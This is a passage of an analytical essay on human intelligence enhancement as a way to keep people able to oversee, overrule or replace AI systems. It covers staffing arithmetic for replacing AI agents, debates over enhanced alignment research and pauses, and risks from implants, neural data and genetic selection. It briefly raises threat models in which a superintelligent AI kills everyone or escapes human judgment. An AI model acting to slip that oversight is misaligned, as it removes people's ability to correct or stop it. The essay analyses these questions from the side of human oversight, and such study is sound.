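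Traits other than intelligence also matter. In *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020) followed 714 people who were graduate students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 1992. Some became leaders in their fields, as professors at top research universities, chief executives or senior government figures. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, a review that covers this study, the leaders differed from the others in interests, values and personality as well as ability, and they worked longer hours. All of the students were already very able, which makes ability look less important than it would in a wider group. Still, the result suggests that a pill that raised only IQ would leave out much of what makes a researcher successful.

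People with the same IQ can also differ in particular abilities. Among 563 of the gifted adolescents, scores in mathematics and verbal reasoning explained 10.5% of the variation in the kind of creative work they later produced, such as patents or papers in the humanities. Adding a test of spatial ability raised that to 18%. Engineers who design machines rely on spatial ability, so an enhancement that raised only verbal reasoning would do little for them.

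### Replacing thirty thousand agents

Fallback mostly depends on how much work people can get through. Anthropic's 30,000 agents give an idea of the scale. An agent can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40. If *s* is how many times faster an agent is than a person, *e* is the share of the work that people have to keep going, and *m* is how much enhancement multiplies a person's output, then the number of people needed is

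$$N = 30{,}000 \times \frac{168}{40} \times \frac{s\,e}{m}$$

METR found that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, so the table includes a case where agents are three times as fast as people and one where their speeds are equal.

| Agent speed | Share of work kept | Human output multiplied by | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | All | 1 | 126,000 |
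| 3 times | All | 1 | 378,000 |
| 3 times | All | 1.2 | 315,000 |
| 3 times | All | 2 | 189,000 |
| 3 times | 5% | 1 | 18,900 |

The table gives a sense of what a hospital system or a grid would face if it came to depend on AI as much as Anthropic's research does. The figures are not staffing estimates, because agents fail at some of their work, wait for computers and repeat each other's efforts. Anthropic's research also isn't an essential service, so no one would lose electricity if all 30,000 agents stopped tomorrow. Doubling everyone's output, which no existing method comes close to doing, would still leave 189,000 jobs to fill. Dropping the 95% of the work that can wait would instead leave about a tenth as many.

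Anthropic expects the ratio to get more extreme. It says 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 if AI becomes much more efficient but people still set its direction. If such a company lost its AI, it would have between 0.1% and 1% of its usual capacity, or between 0.2% and 2% if its staff were twice as productive.

Most essential services need many competent people more than a few brilliant ones. A brilliant dispatcher can send ambulances out in a better order, but the service still needs enough crews to answer every call. Pension offices have to pay millions of people on time. In Ukraine in 2015, crews needed trucks and manual switches to restore the power.

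Some tasks in an emergency do need brilliant people. Someone has to work out why a grid failed in a way nobody has seen before, decide which services to drop, and write instructions that ordinary staff can follow. Choosing the right 5% of the work to keep may be very difficult when an AI has been doing all of it. A few exceptional people could save thousands of others a lot of effort.

Working memory could matter too. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, which reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, partly because people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar code in mind. At that rate, 48 people could do it in a month if the work could be divided evenly. Someone who could keep twice as much in mind might be more than twice as fast at a job like this, though nobody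 knows how to give a healthy adult that ability.

If AI failed and people had to take the work back, the most useful enhancement would probably be faster learning. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Another described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why." People who are out of practice, or never learned the work, can't take over on the first day however intelligent they are. If grid engineers took two years to qualify instead of four, a company could rebuild its staff in half the time. It would still need to start training them before the AI failed, and keep some experienced engineers to teach them.

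### Fewer but better decisions

Taking back decisions from AI requires far fewer people than taking back the work. A board of ten can refuse an upgrade or change an AI system's goals, even if replacing the system would take thousands of staff. The best case for partial enhancement is therefore that it would help a small number of people make better decisions about AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers to solve alignment. AI companies hope to have AI do much of this research, but an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers have failed to solve might already be dangerous. Those researchers also couldn't tell whether its solution was sound. Yudkowsky and Soares consider enhanced humans a safer choice because they would have largely the same emotions and motives as other people. Their example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from a few clues, decades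 before satellite clocks could confirm it. A researcher who could work out alignment in the same way might get it right without first building something that failed.

They say this might work if many enhanced researchers had years or decades to work after a halt to frontier AI development, but that even people much smarter than Einstein probably couldn't win a race against the AI industry.

Shulman's hope that enhancement would improve early decisions about AI depends more on timing. He says enhancement would have to be widely used before advanced AI arrives. That probably leaves only the existing methods for adults, which have small effects, and better sleep and better advisers might improve decisions as much.

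Benson-Tilsen thinks people lack many kinds of ideas, including how to align AI, how to stop its development, and how to persuade nearly everyone to leave it alone for a century. Enhanced people might find a way out that doesn't require solving alignment. He also argues that some problems allow only one attempt. Engineers can usually build something, watch it fail and try again, but they can't if the first superintelligent AI kills everyone. Solving such problems depends more on thinking ahead, so he expects extra intelligence to help with them more than it helps people do damage.

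Benson-Tilsen also suggests that enhancement could make advanced AI less tempting. People want advanced AI partly to cure diseases and invent new technology. If millions of brilliant people were already doing that, he argues, there would be less reason to risk building it. But this would require greatly enhancing a huge number of people, and those who want AI for profit or military advantage would still want it.

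Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument is a version of the "reversal test", which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 to check for bias towards the status quo. He doesn't think the danger from AI would be smaller if everyone were less intelligent, and it seems unlikely that today's level of intelligence happens to be the safest one. So more intelligence would probably reduce the danger. He admits that this isn't a real proof. Someone could reasonably think that lower intelligence would be safer, since a less intelligent species might never have built advanced AI. Even if the argument works, it doesn't show how much safer more intelligence would make people, and a gain of three IQ points might make no noticeable difference.

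### Would a pause hold, and would anyone listen?

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan needs a pause that developers keep to for decades. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But it says verification is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips and electricity have many other uses, and whoever cheats could take the lead. Without such an agreement, Anthropic's own development was speeding up even as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, ETV Bharat noted.

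The plan also assumes that the obstacle to alignment research is a lack of ability. That may be true if the problem needs an idea nobody alive can have. But researchers may also be short of time, money, colleagues, or access to the most advanced models, and a pause would give them time without making anyone smarter. It would make sense to see how far unenhanced researchers get with more of these before concluding that they need enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that such a group would confidently reach a wrong answer, as the alchemists did, and the calculation about unsound proposals shows how easily that could happen.

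Able people also need others to act on what they say. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against flying in such cold weather because they were worried about the rubber seals. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The engineers had found the flaw, but they didn't have the authority to stop the launch.

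Something similar could happen with AI. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax". Amodei has commercial interests and could be wrong. But as the head of a leading AI company, he is about as well informed on this subject as anyone, and he still didn't persuade the president. People with an IQ of 175 might be no more persuasive, especially if few others could follow their reasoning.

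Benson-Tilsen thinks a large number of enhanced people would be harder to ignore. An AI researcher can now dismiss warnings from people who know less about AI than he does. He would find that more difficult if thousands of people were obviously smarter and better informed than him, and nearly all of them agreed that he should stop. This seems plausible for researchers, who care what clever colleagues think of them, but less so for politicians, who answer to voters. The argument also requires the enhanced people to agree with one another.

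He also replies, more generally, that greater intelligence would help to solve hard problems like building wiser institutions and changing people's minds. This is probably true to some extent. But if every obstacle to enhancement counts as a further reason for it, the argument becomes very hard to test.

### When a small gain would be enough

Partial enhancement changes the outcome only when people fall short of what a task requires by no more than the enhancement adds. Suppose, as a great simplification, that judging an AI's plan for the power grid takes an IQ of 150 and a treatment adds ten points. The treatment would make the difference only for engineers between 140 and 150. An engineer at 155 could already judge the plan, and one at 120 still couldn't. If the treatment added three points, about the most that stimulants might provide, it would make the difference only for engineers between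 147 and 150.

If the AI keeps improving, the ability needed to judge its plans may keep rising, and engineers who barely reach that level this year may fall short next year. The same small gain could be useful for a whole career if the AI stopped improving. The engineers could also use that time to study how the AI works, which might help them more than the treatment did.

Enhancement would therefore be most likely to let people take work and decisions back from AI where AI had stopped advancing on the task and people could already almost judge its work. Those people would also need the authority to overrule the AI, and their organisation would need to have kept enough trained staff and manual equipment to carry on without it. For example, a grid company might have twenty engineers who nearly understand why its software runs the network as it does. Enhancement could help them understand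 it well enough to decide to switch it off, but the company would then need several hundred other people to run the substations on site.

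## Could enhancement make matters worse?

Enhancement could make matters worse, most seriously if smarter people built dangerous AI sooner. That risk is speculative because the technology barely exists. The best-documented harm is that several companies have closed or dropped their products, leaving people with implants that nobody will repair.

### Would smarter people build dangerous AI sooner?

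*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every reason Benson-Tilsen could think of why amplifying human intelligence might increase the danger from AI. He doesn't believe all of them, but he says some give him "real pause."

He separates big training runs, which scale up methods that already work, from open-ended research into new ideas. Governments can find and regulate the data centres that training runs need. Open-ended research needs little more than good thinkers and ordinary computers. It also depends most on difficult ideas, so enhancement would probably speed up the AI research that is hardest to police.

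Enhancement would help efforts to restrict AI less than it would help AI research, because much of the work of restricting AI is explaining the danger and negotiating. Suppose that, without enhancement, a treaty to control AI research would take 15 years to agree and the ideas that make AI dangerous would take 30 years to develop. The treaty would then come first. If enhancement triples the speed of the research but doesn't speed up the negotiations, the dangerous ideas arrive after ten years, five years before the treaty.

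Safety research faces a similar race. Suppose dangerous AI is *C* years away and a solution to alignment is *S* years away. If enhancement makes AI development *p* times as fast and alignment research *q* times as fast, alignment comes first only when

$$\frac{S}{q} < \frac{C}{p} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{q}{p} > \frac{S}{C}$$

If solving alignment would take 30 years and building dangerous AI would take 10, enhancement would have to speed up alignment research more than three times as much as AI development for alignment to be solved first. If it sped up both equally, dangerous AI would still come first, and it would come sooner.

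Benson-Tilsen lists reasons to expect enhancement to speed up AI development more than alignment research. AI developers can try many things at once and quickly see what works, whereas alignment researchers can't yet experiment on the systems that worry them most. Alignment researchers also often have to understand one constraint before they can make progress on the next, so extra people help less. He adds that alignment gains most from a few extremely able people, while AI development also gains from many moderately able ones. On that view, a weak enhancement used by millions of people could be worse than a strong one used by a few.

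Fear of enhanced rivals might also make AI developers hurry, or lead one government to rush its AI programme because another was not sharing its enhancement programme. Research on brain emulation could itself lead to new AI.

Benson-Tilsen still expects enhancement to reduce the danger overall. But his list includes an answer to the reversal test: laws and customs have adapted to people as they are and might not keep up with a sudden jump in ability. That seems to me a better argument against sudden change than against enhancement itself.

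Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, and institutions mostly coped. However, it's unclear how much of that rise reflected a real gain in ability.

Benson-Tilsen's argument that enhanced people would make AI less tempting also met objections. A commenter under *New cause area* replied that developers build AI because they think they can and expect it to be cheaper and easier to control than people, not because they fear a shortage of clever humans. Benson-Tilsen answered that his argument matters more in a debate over a worldwide ban, where opponents would say that the world needs AI to cure cancer. Another commenter doubted that society would give up AI if AI could produce such benefits before enhanced people could.

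Writing as tsvibt, he also argues that smarter AI developers would see the danger for themselves and stop, since most of them don't want everyone to die. But one commenter concluded that intelligence does little for "strategic competence", because so few of today's very able people work on the problem. A reply suggested that such competence requires both high ability and other, rarer traits, so raising IQ would still help people who have those traits.

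Timing limits both the danger and the benefit, because strong enhancement would probably arrive before advanced AI only if AI progress stalled or governments held it back for decades. Such a government pause would depend largely on monitoring data centres, and a generation of brilliant people might find a way to build dangerous AI without them.

### Ability without wisdom

Benson-Tilsen compares enhancement that raises IQ but not wisdom to suddenly giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. That child would be a menace, while one who gained both would probably do little harm. One commenter called this the strongest argument against enhancement, because nobody has a test for wisdom comparable to an IQ test, and it's hard to increase a trait you can't measure.

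Benson-Tilsen replies that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, so more brainpower should help with them. This is plausible for predicting what a policy will do, but less so for caring about the people it affects.

Enhancement might also change what people want. A commenter under *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compared this to AI alignment, saying that nobody knows how to greatly increase a mind's intelligence, human or artificial, while keeping its preferences the same. The problem is clearest for adults, who already have values to lose. Deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease with implanted electrodes, has made some patients impulsive or manic. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* (van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers revisit consent throughout a trial, partly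 because an implant can change a participant's sense of self and preferences. But if the implant has changed what a participant wants, her later approval is weaker evidence that she was right to accept it.

One worry about genetic methods is that variants linked to intelligence also cause mental illness or make people less sociable. Benson-Tilsen says higher IQ tends to go with fewer mental disorders, apart from a slight positive correlation with autism. That is reassuring about illness, but it doesn't show how a much larger genetic change would affect someone's kindness or honesty.

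### When the manufacturer closes

Second Sight's Argus II eye implant gave blind people a crude form of vision. The company began phasing it out in 2019 and nearly ran out of money. More than 350 people had received one, and they could no longer get upgrades or repairs, according to Fierce Biotech's *Second Sight's bionic eyes have gone obsolete while still implanted*.

Such a device can stop working suddenly. Barbara Campbell had used hers for four years when she heard it beep in a New York subway station and the patches of light and dark it let her see disappeared. IEEE Spectrum's *Their bionic eyes are now obsolete and unsupported* reported that an implant that no longer works can also interfere with MRI scans and be painful or expensive to remove.

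Autonomic Technologies also closed, and a European doctor reported that people with its headache implant then suffered devastating attacks because they couldn't get simple spare parts, according to Neurotech Reports. Even when the manufacturer survives, someone has to pay to keep the implant working. UNB's *NIH funding cuts threaten patients with experimental brain implants* reported that Carol Seeger's experimental implant relieved her depression for years, but her insurer refused to replace the battery when it died, and the depression returned. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review, describes a trial that made patients give up their implants when it ran short of money, although some were willing to take out second mortgages to keep them.

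Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026) argue that people who benefit from an experimental implant should have guaranteed access to maintenance after the trial. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* reports that no universal legal rule currently establishes who is responsible. Regulators could require companies to set aside money for repairs and to release their software and designs if they close. These measures would help with batteries and spare parts, but a company taking over the device would still need surgeons and engineers who understood it.

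These patients lost an ability that the implant had restored. A healthy person who lost an implant might go back to normal, unless she had let her unaided skills fade, as some people seem to do with AI assistants. Pills and genetic changes carry less of this risk, because a pill's effects wear off and a company can't take back changes to a child's genes.

Competition could make implants hard to refuse. If an implant made grid engineers faster and their company promoted those who had one, the others might accept surgery just to keep up. Once everyone had an implant, it would give no engineer an advantage over her colleagues, but all of them would need the manufacturer's updates. One faulty update could then disable every engineer able to overrule the company's AI.

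The pressure to get an implant would be similar to the pressure people already accept to own a phone or a car, and the public would benefit if implants improved people's work. But replacing an implant, unlike replacing a phone, would require brain surgery.

### Who could read the signals, or change them?

Speech implants can pick up more than a person means to say. In 2025, Erin Kunz, Frank Willett and colleagues found that electrodes placed to detect attempted speech also recorded some silent inner speech. When participants counted coloured shapes in their heads, the decoder could sometimes pick out the numbers. The team also tested a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the user imagined saying a password, which the system recognised more than 98% of the time.

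Devices outside the skull reveal much less, but employers already use them. Managers at a Chinese electric power company have reportedly sent workers home or removed them from critical posts because of readings from sensors in their hats, according to CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026). CalMatters also cites a 2024 study in which two-thirds of the neurotechnology companies surveyed allowed themselves to share data with third parties. Better software may later extract more information from the same recordings, as a Colorado lawmaker warned in The Colorado Sun (2025).

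The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and its health privacy law does not cover most consumer devices, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). Four states have laws in force that name neural data. Mathews's *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (2025) and Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* describe different gaps in these laws.

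| State | In force since | A limit on what the law covers |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Only data used, or meant to be used, to identify someone |
| California | January 2025 | Only businesses that meet the state privacy law's thresholds |
| Montana | October 2025 | Excludes "nonneural" information |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Only the central nervous system |

CalMatters says Vermont also protects brain data to some extent. California has gone further for workers. According to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026), a law signed on 30 September 2026 will ban employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data, starting in January 2027, with fines of up to $500 per violation. The law has a safety exception, so a grid company could probably still monitor its engineers for fatigue.

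Privacy laws don't stop attackers. In 2012, Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of banks, faces and numbers while recording their brain activity with a cheap consumer headset. By the researchers' measure, the brain responses reduced uncertainty about private information, such as which bank a volunteer used, by roughly 15–40%. In 2018, Eduard Marin and colleagues worked out how a widely used neurostimulator communicated by radio. The device neither encrypted its messages nor checked who had sent them, and the researchers showed they could carry out attacks that might endanger a patient.

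These were demonstrations by researchers, and newer devices may be better protected. Since 2023, American law has required manufacturers seeking approval for internet-connected medical devices to show how they will find and fix security flaws. But that protection depends on the manufacturer staying in business, and an abandoned implant may still work for years with no one to patch it.

An attacker who took over a brain implant that controls a cursor could read its signals or move the cursor, but couldn't put a thought into the user's head, because the implant only records. Devices that stimulate the brain carry a greater risk. Current stimulation is too crude to create a particular belief, but it could affect a decision by changing the user's mood or impulsiveness. If people ever relied on such devices to judge AI, whoever controlled the devices could influence those judgments.

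### Would a small group get ahead?

New methods of enhancement would probably be expensive at first, and a small enhanced group could soon make up a majority of the most able people. The table shows what would happen if a random 1% of the population gained one, two or three SDs and nobody else changed.

| Gain for the enhanced 1% | Their share of people above IQ 145 | Their share of people above IQ 160 |
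|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 15% | 30% |
| 2 SDs | 54% | 88% |
| 3 SDs | 79% | 98% |

If only enhanced people could judge an AI's work, everyone else would have to take their word for whether to switch it off. They might be right, but they might also have a financial stake in the AI, or have picked up the same mistakes at the same few schools. Benson-Tilsen himself lists the danger that an early group of enhanced people could become close-knit, check one another's errors less, and persuade society to let them build AI.

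His answer is to make the technology cheap and available to everyone. He argues that majorities usually restrain dangerous minorities, and that widespread enhancement would strengthen the majority too. This could work in the long run, but it doesn't deal with the first decades, when few people would have access. Genetic methods have a further problem, because accurate polygenic scores for an ancestry group require data from that group.

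A commenter under *New cause area* feared that enhancement could lead to discrimination, which he considered worse than unequal access. If Bulgarians adopted genetic enhancement and Romanians banned it, he wrote, Bulgarians would probably come to treat Romanians as inferior, judging by history. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary so much, and overlap so much with other children, that no clear line would separate the two groups. This argument is more convincing for a gain of five points than for one of fifty, and people have discriminated over much smaller differences.

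Dictatorships might also impose traits on their citizens, and democracies might then feel pressure to follow. Benson-Tilsen points out that dictatorships could already force parents to use embryo testing and apparently don't, though he accepts that stronger methods would give them more reason to do so. He would oppose any work on a polygenic score for obedience.

Unequal access to enhancement also has to be compared with unequal control of AI. A few companies already control the most capable systems, so enhancement could spread power more widely by enabling more people to question them, even if those people were an elite.

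### Choosing for children

Embryos can't consent to selection or editing. No one consents to the genes they get by chance either, and parents make many choices that shape a child for life. But a child usually has some chance to resist her parents' plans as she grows up, whereas she can't undo a choice about her genome. Another commenter worried that people who now blame luck for their traits could blame their parents instead, including parents who had declined to enhance them.

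Benson-Tilsen says he would accept that cost as a parent, and that the objection would apply to almost any new benefit parents could give or withhold. He is more concerned about pressure on parents. He wants a "motivational firewall" between his hope that enhanced people will reduce the danger from AI and the reasons parents are given for using the technology. Otherwise, governments could use humanity's needs to justify coercion. The firewall would also protect children from being expected to do a particular job, since a girl whose parents chose her genes so that she could help solve alignment might want to be a musician.

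Some genetic edits would pass to the child's descendants. Someone with an edit on one copy of a chromosome passes it to about half of her children. If she and her descendants have two children each, every later generation will contain one carrier on average, unless the edit affects their chances of having children. Embryo selection doesn't create new variants, and later parents could use it to avoid passing on a harmful edit, but only if they knew about the edit and could afford IVF.

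Adults could consent for themselves, which is a good reason to prefer adult methods if they can be made to work.

### Would the promise weaken support for slowing AI?

If voters expect implants to let them keep up with AI, they may see less need to slow it down. In January 2026, Olson reported that Musk had presented Neuralink's plan to produce more implants as part of an effort to help people keep pace with superintelligent AI that might go wrong. A government that wanted to avoid regulating AI could cite such promises.

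There seems to be no direct evidence that the promise of enhancement reduces support for slowing AI. Researchers could test this by telling half of a survey sample about enhancement and then asking everyone whether governments should slow AI.

Climate researchers have tested a similar worry about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. In 2016, Christine Merk and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 650 people, some of whom learned about this technology before deciding whether to pay to offset carbon emissions. Those who had learned about it paid for more offsets than the others did. Perhaps hearing about such a drastic remedy made the problem seem more serious. People might react differently to brain implants, which sound more appealing than a chemical haze.

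Many advocates of enhancement also support slowing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt, Benson-Tilsen calls a pause or slowdown the top priority, and Musk's AI company backed Amodei's call.
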